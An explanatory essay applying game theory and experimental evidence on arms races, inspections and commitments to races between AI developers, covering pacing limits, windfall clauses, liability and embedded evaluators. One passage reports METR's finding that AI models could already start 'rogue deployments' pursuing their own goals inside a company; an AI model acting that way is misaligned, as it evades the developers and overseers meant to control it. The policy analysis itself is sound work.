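A state that fears its rival's weapons can also attack before the rival has them. In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) argue that this threat keeps the peace if everyone can see who is arming. A weaker state knows that a large investment in weapons would provoke an attack, so it doesn't invest. If it can arm in secret, it may try to finish its weapons before its rival notices, and the rival may attack on suspicion alone.

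A simplified version shows how often such attacks would be mistaken. Suppose a preventive war always succeeds, and the stronger state loses 2 by fighting it but 8 if the rival becomes armed. The stronger state will attack without evidence if it thinks the chance that the rival is arming is at least 25%. If it never attacked without evidence, the rival would arm in secret. If it always did, the rival would have no reason to arm, and the attacks would have no purpose. In equilibrium, the rival arms just often enough to keep the suspicion at 25%, and the stronger state sometimes attacks. Three-quarters of the attacks made without evidence then hit a state that wasn't arming. If the stronger state lost only 1 by fighting, the share would rise to seven-eighths, because it would act on a weaker suspicion.

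Debs and Monteiro use the argument to help explain the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. In a reply at Duck of Minerva, the political scientist David Lake singled out the delay between investing in weapons and becoming stronger, which gives the other side time to attack.

Doubt can also protect a weak state. In *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (2008), Baliga and Sjöström consider a small power that can refuse arms inspections, so that a big power can't tell whether it has weapons of mass destruction. This doubt alone may deter an attack, which gives the small power less reason to acquire the weapons. For example, if the big power would gain 1 by attacking an unarmed state and lose 4 by attacking an armed one, a 20% chance of weapons is enough to deter it. Compulsory inspections would remove this protection from the 80% of such states that are unarmed, and some of them might then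 arm.

Suspicion provokes an attack in one argument and prevents it in the other because the two arguments concern different stages of weapons development. An attacker can still stop an unfinished program, but a state with finished weapons can use them against the attacker. If a state is suspected of being between these stages, its rival may have reasons both to attack and to hold back.

### Inspections that expose their host

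Two rivals could save money by agreeing not to arm, yet such agreements are rare. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Coe and Vaynman attribute this mainly to the difficulty of monitoring. Inspectors must see enough to detect cheating, but what they see may also help the inspecting side to attack.

Suppose a state would gain 3 by cheating undetected and lose 2 if caught. To deter cheating, inspectors need at least a 60% chance of catching it. Suppose also that the state's rival would find an attack worthwhile if it could locate more than half of the state's forces. The two can agree if inspections that catch 60% of violations reveal 30% of the forces, but not if they reveal 60%, because inspections strict enough to deter cheating would then make an attack worthwhile. Coe and Vaynman find that their main results still hold when both sides can arm.

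Their evidence comes from Iraq's weapons programs after the 1991 Gulf War, the arms competition among the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. These cases account for almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries. In Iraq, inspectors looking for banned weapons could also learn things that would help Iraq's enemies attack it. In 1955 the Soviet Union rejected President Eisenhower's "open skies" plan to let each side photograph the other's territory from the air. Schelling thought such openness valuable because each side could show that it was not preparing to attack. But even in 1961 the Soviet Union had very few long-range missiles, and aerial photographs could have shown the United States where they were.

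A refusal to admit inspectors is weak evidence on its own, because a state that planned to cheat would refuse them too. The timing of later agreements is better evidence for Coe and Vaynman's theory. By 1972, when the superpowers first limited their long-range missiles, each side could already count the other's missile silos by satellite, without inspectors, and each had missiles on submarines that an attacker would struggle to find. But relations had also improved by then, so monitoring may not have been the only reason for the agreement.

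Vaynman's later book examines how political change, such as new leaders or social unrest, may also make agreements possible by creating uncertainty, according to New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026).

### When the disaster would strike everyone

In Baliga and Sjöström's model, fear can spread without anyone attacking. It requires only that the game is an assurance game for most players and that they differ in ways their rivals can't see. Developers of a dangerous technology may differ in how dangerous they privately believe it is.

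In the one-shot game from the first section, where a joint halt is worth 10 to each developer, a developer that puts the chance of disaster at q and the chance that its rival continues at p should continue if q is less than 1/(3 − 2p). Suppose each developer's private estimate of the danger is equally likely to lie anywhere between 30% and 60%, and neither changes its estimate because of the other's. One in nine developers then has an estimate below a third and continues whatever its rival does. Others continue because they fear facing such a rival, and the same chain of reasoning ends with everyone continuing. If the estimates range from 30% to 70% instead, the chain can stop with only a quarter of developers continuing.

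Governments in Baliga and Sjöström's model must decide before they can see what their rival does, and this makes a large difference. If a developer can stop first and its rival will see this at once, eight in nine rivals will stop too. A developer with an estimate of 45% then expects about 9.2 from stopping first, compared with 5.5 from a joint race. This kind of fear is therefore most dangerous when rivals are slow to learn of a halt.

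Baliga and Sjöström's argument applies to other games with the same structure, so talk could break the chain of mistrust among developers as it could among governments. But talk works well only if very few developers would continue whatever their rivals did, and one in nine is far more than in Baliga and Sjöström's favorable cases.

Kydd's small steps are possible only if developers can divide the decision into parts. A permanent halt is all or nothing, so it leaves no room for a trial, but developers that can slow down and speed up again could begin with a short pause. A developer that never stops would immediately reveal itself by continuing. A self-interested rival could pause too, in the hope of gaining more later. To rule out such a rival, the pause would have to make it lose more than it expected to gain by deception.

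Schelling's model of surprise attack and Debs and Monteiro's model of preventive war both depend on one side being able to strike the other. Baliga and Sjöström (2019), in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, find that aggression by one side encourages aggression by the other when conflict does little harm and moving first brings a large advantage. Otherwise, it makes the other side more cautious. A company usually can't destroy a rival's laboratory, so the rival's early lead gives it no reason to attack preventively, though it may still have a reason to race.

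The conflict between transparency and security also depends largely on the threat of attack. A company that admits inspectors may lose trade secrets, but it doesn't usually make itself easier to attack. If the developers are states that could bomb or sabotage each other's facilities, revealing a facility's location is dangerous, and an inspector can hardly confirm that work there has stopped without knowing where it is.

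## Do people in experiments stop as the theory predicts?

Experimenters have tested parts of the theory on people who stand to gain or lose a few dollars or euros, because they cannot stage a race that ends in real ruin. The theory predicts fairly well how groups respond to a shared danger and how long rivals hold out against each other. It does much worse at predicting how people in a race respond to a higher risk.

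### A loss shared by ten people

In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) divided 500 students at the University of Magdeburg into groups of ten. Each player could buy up to 20 poker chips for the group, the first ten at €0.10 each and the next ten at €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each of the ten members, whoever had bought it. If the group bought fewer chips than a threshold number, every member lost €15.

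Some groups knew the threshold was exactly 150 chips. Others knew only a range around 150, and a computerized wheel picked the threshold from that range after everyone had chosen. Before buying, players proposed a target for the group and pledged an amount of their own, but neither was binding.

In theory, the outcome depends on the width of the range. An expensive chip costs its buyer €0.95 after the €0.05 it returns. If the range is 10 chips wide, one more chip lowers the chance of the €15 loss by 10 percentage points, which is worth €1.50 to the buyer. If the range is 20 chips wide, the chip is worth only €0.75. The players are therefore in an assurance game if the range is narrower than 15/0.95, or about 15.8 chips, and in a prisoner's dilemma if it is wider. In the prisoner's dilemma, the group as a whole would still gain by buying enough chips to be safe.

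| Threshold | Chips needed to be safe | Average chips bought | Result for the ten groups | Players who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 150 | 151 | Eight avoided the loss | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 155 | 154 | Four were safe, six had a 20% to 70% chance of the loss | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 160 | 117 | All ten took the loss | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 165 | 113 | All ten took the loss | 46% |
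| 100 to 200 | 200 | 77 | Nine took the loss, one had a 93% chance of it | 18% |

Cooperation collapsed between the second and third rows, where the theory predicts the switch. The first and last rows come from an experiment that Barrett and Dannenberg published in 2012, which also found that uncertainty about the size of the loss did not affect cooperation. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that groups cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when they face none.

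These results support the idea that a modest change in the danger can turn one game into the other. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, a wider range means a lower hazard, because each step tests a smaller share of the possible danger levels. The first row is also encouraging about assurance games, because most groups reached the safe equilibrium with only unenforced pledges, even though buying nothing was an equilibrium too.

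The game differs from a technology race. Players bought their chips only once, all at the same time, so nobody could stop first and wait for a response. Nobody could get ahead of anyone else. The group had to act to avoid the loss, whereas developers have to stop to avoid disaster. Each player also had a separate €20, so nobody left with less money than they came with.

### Holding out against a rival

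When news of a halt travels slowly, firms that have passed the ceiling are in a war of attrition. In *War of Attrition*, Oprea, Wilson and Zillante (2010) tested Fudenberg and Tirole's 1986 model of such a contest on 190 people at two American universities. Each participant played 20 rounds with changing partners.

Each round began with two firms in a market that was usually too small for both. Each firm earned 100 points a second while they shared it. If one left, it could not return, and the other earned 400 points a second. Staying cost each firm an amount per second that its rival did not know. A firm with a cost of 250 therefore lost 150 points a second while it waited and gained 150 a second if it outlasted its rival. The round had a 1% chance of ending each second, which gave players a reason not to wait too long.

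The model predicts that the higher-cost firm will leave first, and it predicts the time of that exit. Oprea and colleagues tested this in the second half of each session, using rounds that lasted long enough for the predicted exit to happen. The higher-cost firm left first in 76% of pairs and the lower-cost firm in 18%. In the other 6%, the round ended before either left. The median difference between the actual and predicted exit times was zero. Participants can't have solved the differential equation behind the prediction, so they must have found roughly the right timing by simpler means.

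The experiment also offers some evidence about firms that never stop. Costs ranged from 95 to 405 in half the sessions and from 40 to 460 in the other half. A firm with a cost below 100 makes money even in a shared market, so it has no reason to leave. The chance of meeting such a rival was about 2% with the narrow range and 14% with the wide one. According to the model, a firm with a cost of 250 should hold out for about 30 seconds with the narrow range and 23 with the wide one. Contests did end sooner with the wide range, as predicted. But the wide range also included more firms with costs above 400, which should leave at once, so typical contests would have been shorter even if nobody had worried about rivals that never leave.

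In this experiment, it makes sense for a firm to give way to a stubborn rival because leaving stops its losses, whereas a firm facing such a rival in Fudenberg and Koh's model does better to keep racing. The experiment therefore supports the general theory of wars of attrition, but it doesn't test whether low trust leads to ruin. It also doesn't test the effect of slow news, since players saw at once when a rival left.

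The theory has predicted behavior less well in other waiting games. Oprea and colleagues describe an experiment by Bilodeau, Childs and Mestelman (2004) in which three players knew one another's payoffs, and one of them had to volunteer to end the wait. Subgame perfection predicted which player would volunteer, but that player did so only 41% of the time. The ceiling also depends on players working out what others will do later, so this result is a reason for caution about it, especially with three or more firms.

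### Responding to unreliable signs

Developers that can slow down and speed up again have to keep track of each other. *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette, 2015) studied how well people cooperate when they can't be sure what a partner has done. In the experiment, 206 participants played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in the laboratory at New York University. After each round, there was a 90% chance that the same pair would play again. On average, mutual cooperation earned each player 42 points a round and mutual defection 20. A player who defected alone earned 50 and left the other with 12.

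One set of participants saw exactly what their partners did. In a second set, a signal reported each player's choice but was wrong 10% of the time, and both partners saw both signals. In the third set, the signals were equally unreliable, but each player saw only the signal about the partner's choice. This private version is the hardest in theory, because a player can't tell whether the partner has just received a false alarm.

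In the last four matches of each session, participants cooperated in 46% of choices with perfect observation, 58% with shared signals and 46% with private ones. Private signals harmed cooperation far less than the theory had suggested. The higher figure for shared signals doesn't show that noise helps. An experiment by Fudenberg and colleagues in 2012 also found more cooperation with a little noise, but one by Aoyagi and Fréchette in 2009 found less.

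Participants were lenient when signals were noisy. Their most common cooperative strategies overlooked a single bad signal, whereas the most common ones under perfect observation responded to the first defection. If two cooperating players shared their signals and both defected forever after the first bad one, a false alarm would occur in 19% of rounds, and they would keep on average only 37% of the gain from full cooperation.

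Leniency delays the response to a partner who really is cheating. A player who waits for two bad signals in a row takes 2.3 rounds on average to respond to a partner who always defects, compared with 1.1 for a player who responds to the first bad signal. For developers that have agreed to pace, leniency would work like a longer deployment lag, giving a secret racer more time to build its lead.

Larger groups may find this harder. Aoyagi and colleagues cite experiments by Duffy and Ochs (2009) in which players met a different member of their group in each round and couldn't see what happened between the others. Cooperation failed even in groups where an equilibrium could have sustained it. In later experiments, cooperation survived only in very small groups. Several developers that could each watch only one rival at a time might have the same difficulty.

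The evidence applies better to pacing than to permanent halts. Participants in this experiment got prompt signals that were not fully reliable, unlike the delayed but accurate news in Fudenberg and Koh's models. Cheating gave a player a gain for only one round and no lasting lead, and nothing the players did could cause a disaster.

### People in a race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) ran an experiment closer to a technology race in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 338 people online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, a player chose "Safe" development, which moved it one step forward, or "Unsafe", which moved it one and a half steps and also paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players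 split the prize.

A player who won the race could also lose everything they had earned. The chance of this was the fraction of their choices that had been Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. Players who lost the race did not face this risk.

In a race of nine rounds, the average length, two players who always choose Safe get 59 points each. If both always choose Unsafe, they expect 61 points each at the 10% maximum, but only 27 at 60% and 7 at 90%. But even at 90%, a player whose rival always chooses Safe can expect 99 points by choosing Unsafe once, because a lead of half a step wins the whole prize. The smallest lead also wins in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

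Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions in advance, and neither held. Participants chose Unsafe about as often at a maximum risk of 90% as at 60%. Their attitudes to risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, also did not predict how they played.

The first failure is a problem for the theory. Fernández Domingos and Han analyze a simplified game in which players have only four strategies. They can always play Safe, always play Unsafe, or start with either one and then copy the rival's last move. In equilibrium, players start with Unsafe at 60% and with Safe at 90%. In a version where successful strategies spread through a population, Unsafe choices fall from 98% to 2% between these two levels. The model matches participants' choices much better if success has only a weak influence on which strategies spread and players often change strategy at random. But it then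 no longer predicts a sharp switch from Unsafe to Safe.

After these results, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. The clearest was that people followed their rivals. Among participants who were level with their rival and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. The evidence about falling behind is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one ahead was less likely to switch to Unsafe, but this was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. When a player had just chosen Unsafe and the rival Safe, the estimates were slightly in the opposite direction. A new experiment would have to test these patterns, since the search for them began only after the planned tests had failed.

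Following a rival resembles the pacing strategy, in which a firm matches any increase in its rival's speed. But the experiment left out the shared disaster. A careful player was safe however reckless its rival was, and holding back couldn't protect the other player. Players also couldn't stop for good, so the results don't show whether people would stop at the ceiling or race to ruin.

Role-playing exercises allow a richer story but give up experimental control. A group of academics has been developing *Intelligence Rising*, a tabletop game about the future of AI, since 2019. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), the game's simulations support fears that runaway competition will lead to the reckless adoption of unsafe technology. But the designers decide how competition works in the game, so this is weak evidence about competition in the real world.

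### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play Fernández Domingos and Han's race and compared them with the human participants. The table shows how often each chose Unsafe in the first five rounds.

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
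| Human participants | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

GPT-5.4-nano's average is close to the human average, but this doesn't mean that it plays like a person. The human participants ranged from almost always choosing Safe to almost always choosing Unsafe, while each model kept to a narrower range. People responded mainly to the rival's last move, as did Claude Sonnet 5. GPT-5-nano's choices depended more on the gap between the players, and two Gemini models' choices depended more on the level of risk.

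It isn't clear how well the seven models understood the race, because Pham and colleagues ran their main test of understanding on a different, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. That model recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time, and the expected payoff 17% of the time. The seven models may do better on the same test.

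The prompt can also change whether a model takes more or fewer risks when it falls behind. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when it was in the lead and 33% when it was last. When the prompt described the company's executive as very willing to take risks, the model chose Unsafe 63% of the time in the lead and 50% in last place.

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) describes a game in which language models face a shared disaster but do not race. Each player starts with 40 units and can pay 0, 2 or 4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the group pays in less than 120 in total, there is a 10%, 50% or 90% chance that everyone loses what they have left. A player who pays nothing in a group that misses the target can expect to keep 36, 20 or 4 units, while one who pays 2 each round in a group that reaches it keeps 20. Paying is therefore worthwhile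 at 90%, if the others pay enough too, but not at 10%. In rounds 1, 5 and 10, the models also answer questions about the rules and payoffs, so a researcher can check whether a model that pays nothing at 90% has understood what it could lose.

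## Which commitments could make it safe to stop?

Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* that people can gain by giving up options, because a rival who sees that they cannot back down may choose differently. Developers who want to stop can use this idea, but the option they should give up depends on the game they are playing.

In the one-shot game from the first section, developer A can make B stop by visibly stopping if the chance of disaster is 50%, but not if it is 10%. At 10%, A should instead promise to stop if B stops and to race if B races. B then chooses between a joint halt, worth 10, and a joint race, worth 9.

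### "We stop if you stop"

A conditional promise must bind the developer that makes it. Once B has stopped, A would get 13.5 by continuing and 10 by stopping, so A must face a penalty of more than 3.5 for breaking its promise. Also, if A and B each promise to stop only after the other has stopped, both continue. An assurance contract avoids this problem by taking effect for everyone as soon as the last party signs.

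Both sides must also be able to check the condition. Suppose B announces a halt but continues in secret. If A finds out at once, it continues too, and both get 9. If A never finds out, B gets 13.5. So B will stop honestly only if A has at least a 78% chance of catching it. At a 50% chance of disaster, B has no reason to cheat, since it would get only 7.5 even if A never noticed. Monitoring therefore matters most while the technology is moderately dangerous.

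Some promises depend on things that a rival can't check. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a pause because he believes AI can be built safely, but adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". The promise may be sincere, but a rival can't see what Anthropic believes, though it could see a test result or an idle data center if given access.

### Trading knowledge for restraint

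Stafford and Trager study a pact between two states racing toward a breakthrough in AI that would give the winner a lasting advantage. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one. In return, the laggard does no research of its own. If either breaks the pact, both go back to racing.

The leader is then sure to finish first, and the laggard gets new technology without doing the research. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, each period of research costs a state 1 and causes accidents, with an average loss of 0.25 to each state. While the pact lasts, the laggard saves the 1, and each state's expected loss from accidents falls from 0.5 to 0.25.

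In this example, the pact works only if the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind. If the laggard is one behind, it would rather try to overtake. If it is three or more behind, it poses too little threat for the leader to keep sharing. Higher stakes can make the pact possible. If losing the race reduced a developer's payoff by 1 per period instead of 4, the leader would refuse to share at any gap.

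The leader could offer money instead of knowledge, but such a deal can fail. The gap would grow while the laggard did no research, and eventually the leader could stop paying without fear of a new race. The laggard would foresee this and start racing before then, so the leader would have no reason to pay at all. Sharing knowledge keeps the gap constant, so the laggard can always threaten to resume racing.

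The main objection is that either side might cheat. Stafford and Trager reply that the pact can survive in some cases even if the leader can't see the laggard's research. If the breakthrough is far off, or accidents are likely or severe, secret research isn't worth the expense. The pact can also survive if the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries, as long as the leader shares them on a fixed schedule. But this version can collapse through bad luck, because the laggard can't tell whether a leader that shares nothing has found nothing new or is cheating.

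Stafford and Trager's historical case is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. States without nuclear weapons objected to the first American and Soviet draft, and the final text of 1968 promised them civilian nuclear technology. Some studies suggest that sharing this technology makes the states that receive it more likely to seek weapons. Stafford and Trager answer that one of these studies also found that joining the treaty makes a state less likely to start a weapons program. This finding is weak evidence that the bargain worked, since states with little interest in weapons may have been the most willing to join.

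The pact restrains only the laggard, and a leader that continues alone still moves the frontier. But having to share could make the leader stop sooner. Suppose the leader in Fudenberg and Koh's market-share example had to give its rival one level for every level it gained. Its market share would never grow, so its only proportional gain would be the 0.3 from the growing prize. It would want to stop at level 1.01, the best common date, instead of at the ceiling of 3.47. The threat of a new race would still have to be strong enough to keep the leader from breaking the pact.

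### Sharing the prize

In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a windfall clause, under which AI developers promise in advance to give away much of any extremely large profits. Bova and colleagues add the clause to Armstrong and colleagues' model, where it reduces enmity because the winner has less to keep. If developers pledge a share τ of the prize, enmity is multiplied by

(1 − τ) / (1 − τd),

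where d measures how they feel about the money going to the chosen causes. It is 0 if they value this as much as keeping the money, and 1 if they think it as bad as the disaster.

The table applies the formula, with d = 0.4, to the narrow race, in which the developers' capabilities are 1.0 and 0.9 and enmity is 0.5.

| Share of the prize pledged | Chance of disaster | Leader's payoff | Laggard's payoff |
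|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 68% | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| 87% | 0% | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| 100% | 0% | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The leader does best by pledging 87%, which is just enough to remove the danger. It gives away most of the prize but is certain to survive to receive the rest. A leader far enough ahead to take every precaution would gain nothing from the clause, so developers may find it easier to agree to one before they know who is ahead. With two developers, an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 2, pledging the whole prize in advance benefits both if d is below about 0.42.

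Bova and colleagues suggest an assurance contract. The main objection is that the winner might not pay, since a company with such powerful technology might be able to defy the courts. Bova and colleagues reply that developers have a strong incentive to find a credible way to bind themselves, and that they would rarely want to leave the clause after learning each other's capabilities.

This reply covers the period before anyone wins, but a developer is most tempted to break the promise after winning. Suppose that in the narrow race both developers think the winner has only a 50% chance of honoring an 87% pledge. The chance of disaster is then 71%, not much lower than the 80% without a clause. For the pledge to be reliable, the money or shares would have to be out of the winner's control before the race ended.

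### Paying for the danger in advance

Tan proposes a penalty that falls only on the state that deploys an unsafe system. A shared disaster doesn't affect a state's choice between leading and following if the risk is the same either way, but a private penalty does. If the leader owes P when its system fails, and the follower gets no share of the prize, a state prefers to lead once the value of a safe system exceeds

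(I + (1 − q)P) / q,

where I is the cost of deployment and q is the chance that the system is safe. The two states together gain from deployment only above (I + 2(1 − q)D)/q, because both suffer the damage D. The two thresholds are equal when P = 2D. With a deployment cost of 10, an 80% chance of safety and damage of 100, a liability of 200 raises the value at which a state prefers to lead from 12.5 to 62.5.

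Tan concludes that this closes the suicide region, but it does so only for the two states taken together. At a value of 62.5, the leader still expects to lose 20 after allowing for the liability. It is willing to deploy because it would also lose 20 by following.

Nobody could pay twice the cost of a global catastrophe, and there might be no court left to collect it. To meet this objection, Tan proposes that the developer hand over a deposit in advance, which it would lose if it deployed without an independent safety certificate, whether or not a disaster follows. A smaller liability would still help. In the example, a liability of 50 doubles the threshold to 25.

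In Tan's formula, a developer pays the liability only if the system fails, so the required sum looks larger than it needs to be. If an uncertified developer were certain to lose its deposit, a deposit of 2(1 − q)D would have the same effect, which in the example is 40 instead of 200.

It is less clear who could hold such a deposit for two rival states. But one state might gain by binding itself, much as Schelling suggested. Suppose only A faces the liability of 200. A will not deploy first until the value reaches 62.5, even if it expects B to deploy. B therefore needn't fear that A will deploy first, and can wait until deployment is worthwhile in its own right, at 37.5. If fear would otherwise have made one of them deploy at 12.5, A loses nothing by binding itself, because leading and following were equally bad at that point. This works only if B can see the deposit and A can't take it back.

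### What outsiders can see now

Outsiders have only recently begun to examine AI companies' unreleased systems systematically. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), companies gave METR, an independent evaluator, access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored AI and how quickly it was improving. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, the companies were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, and no existing regulation was designed to measure what METR studied.

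METR concluded that AI models could already start small "rogue deployments", in which they pursue their own goals inside a company. This finding is a reason to doubt the assumption in Fudenberg and Koh's model of hidden progress that a system harms nobody until its developer deploys it.

The exercise shows that companies will admit outsiders, but it would be slow to detect a secret race. METR published its findings in May, about seven weeks after the period they covered. If it repeated the exercise every six months, a company that sped up just after one assessment could go unnoticed for more than seven months. The companies also approved what METR disclosed about them, so a rival can't be sure why something is missing. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) still makes a good case for assessing whole companies periodically instead of testing single models on release, since a company can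 use a model internally long before releasing it.

In September, Amodei (2026) proposed a more continuous arrangement in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like employees', as some bank supervisors do at banks. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine the training process as well as finished models. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for others, and Amodei reported in November that the evaluators had begun work.

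A company can benefit from admitting evaluators even if its rivals don't. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of permanent halts, the value of stopping first depends on how quickly the rival learns of the halt, not on how much the halting firm knows about its rival. In the model's exponential example, if evaluators publicly confirmed halts and so cut the average delay in learning of them from two years to one month, a firm would need only a 5% chance that its rival is rational, instead of 17%, before it stopped first.

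OpenAI's pause is an example of what happens without such evaluators. In an essay of 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that the company had paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September, "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI", according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). If rivals learned of the pause only from the essay, they could not have responded to it for at least two months.

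The rest of Amodei's September plan depends on other companies and governments. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. They would need government support to do this, because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Democratic governments would then seek agreements with authoritarian ones. In November he proposed legislation based on risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, pacing, and a speed limit to prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement.

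### What should a limit measure?

Evaluators need a rule to check, such as a limit on the computing power that companies use to make AI more capable. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) point out that companies would try to relabel their work to avoid such a limit. Counting everything a company does toward the limit would prevent this but discourage safety research. They therefore exclude some activities, but would rather count harmless work by mistake than miss work that speeds up progress.

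A limit on computing also does not cover improvements in efficiency. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a commentator from METR who thinks these improvements account for a very large part of the acceleration in AI research.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposes measuring the models instead, using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. The logarithm of perplexity is the loss, and a lower loss means better predictions. According to The Rupture Brief, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems when the loss reached about 0.76. Developers would agree on a series of limits and pass each one only when they could understand and monitor their models well enough. This resembles Fudenberg and Koh's pacing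 strategy, except that progress would come in steps.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomes the proposal and publishes the losses of Anthropic's models, but sees several problems with using loss as a limit. One is that companies test their models on their own private code, so their losses aren't comparable. An outside evaluator could fix this by testing every model on the same hidden text.

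Kaplan's other main objection, which is harder to answer, is that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capability. If companies limited only loss, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous.

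Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates that, among models anyone can download, capability has grown 52% as fast at fixed perplexity as it has among the best models overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. A limit on perplexity might therefore at most halve the speed of progress.

In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing example, safety advances at half of the firms' top speed. If a limit held the firms to 52% of that speed, the gap between the frontier and the safe level would grow by 0.02 levels per unit of time, compared with 0.5 at full speed. At 75%, it would grow by 0.25. Ivanov warns that the estimate may not apply to the leading companies' private models, especially once a limit gives them a reason to improve in other ways.

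Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. This could also weaken conditional promises, which are of little use if the parties can't agree whether the conditions have been met.

### Do such rules protect the leaders?

Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but asks whether the industry should regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed slowing it down. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

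The charge is stronger against a common limit on speed than against one on the level of technology. A speed limit preserves the leader's advantage for as long as the limit lasts, while a limit on level lets laggards catch up as the leader waits, as they do in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy. Expensive audits could hurt small companies under either rule. A leader has a selfish reason to propose a speed limit, so proposing one is weak evidence that the leader is trustworthy. Admitting evaluators is somewhat better evidence because it exposes the company to criticism.

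A rule that protects the leaders may still reduce the danger. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, fewer firms can improve welfare. But the public would then pay for safety through higher profits for a few companies, which is a reason to combine the rule with something like a windfall clause.

Other critics think Amodei's plan is too weak. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China. The AI Futures Project, for which he writes, wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China were determined to race anyway, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing.

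Such a pause would work like the risky first step in Kydd's theory of trust. It would be evidence of American good faith only if China could see that the pause was real, and if a government that planned to exploit China would be unwilling to pause. Amodei objects that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. How much this objection should count against a temporary pause depends on how much of its lead the United States would lose before it noticed that China was still racing.

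### Which part of the problem each measure changes

| Measure | What it changes in the models | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Raise the detection rate ω and shorten the deployment lag L | They can't tell whether a developer that is still racing would stop if its rival did |
| Limit on computing or loss | Brings the speed of development closer to g, the speed of safety research | Developers can improve in ways the limit doesn't count |
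| Knowledge-sharing pact | Fixes the gap between rivals and keeps the threat to resume | Often works only for certain gaps, and the leader continues |
| Windfall clause | Lowers enmity η, or raises the follower's share S | The winner may refuse to pay |
| Liability | Adds a private cost P to unsafe deployment | Somebody must hold the deposit and certify safety |
| Early pause that can be reversed | May raise trust ℓ | A rival may not see it or believe it |

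When trust is low, faster detection alone can backfire by tempting each firm to wait for proof that its rival has stopped, and inspections between states may help one side attack the other.

Reporting how capable a developer has become creates another risk. Pachocki acknowledges that publishing OpenAI's losses gives competitors a clearer picture of its position, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model, such knowledge can make developers in a close race more reckless. An evaluator could reduce this risk by reporting only whether each developer had stayed within the agreed limit.

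Tan expects verification to calm a race while both sides are far from success, but to provoke a sprint near the end. Suppose a laggard learns that its rival will soon deploy a system with an 80% chance of being safe. The laggard could deploy its own system first, but with only a 40% chance of safety. If deployment costs 10 and a disaster costs 100, the laggard gains by deploying first when the prize for a safe system is worth more than 125. If the winner had to give the loser a fifth of the prize, that threshold would rise to 312.5. If the loser's share were a third, the laggard would not gain by deploying first, however valuable the prize.
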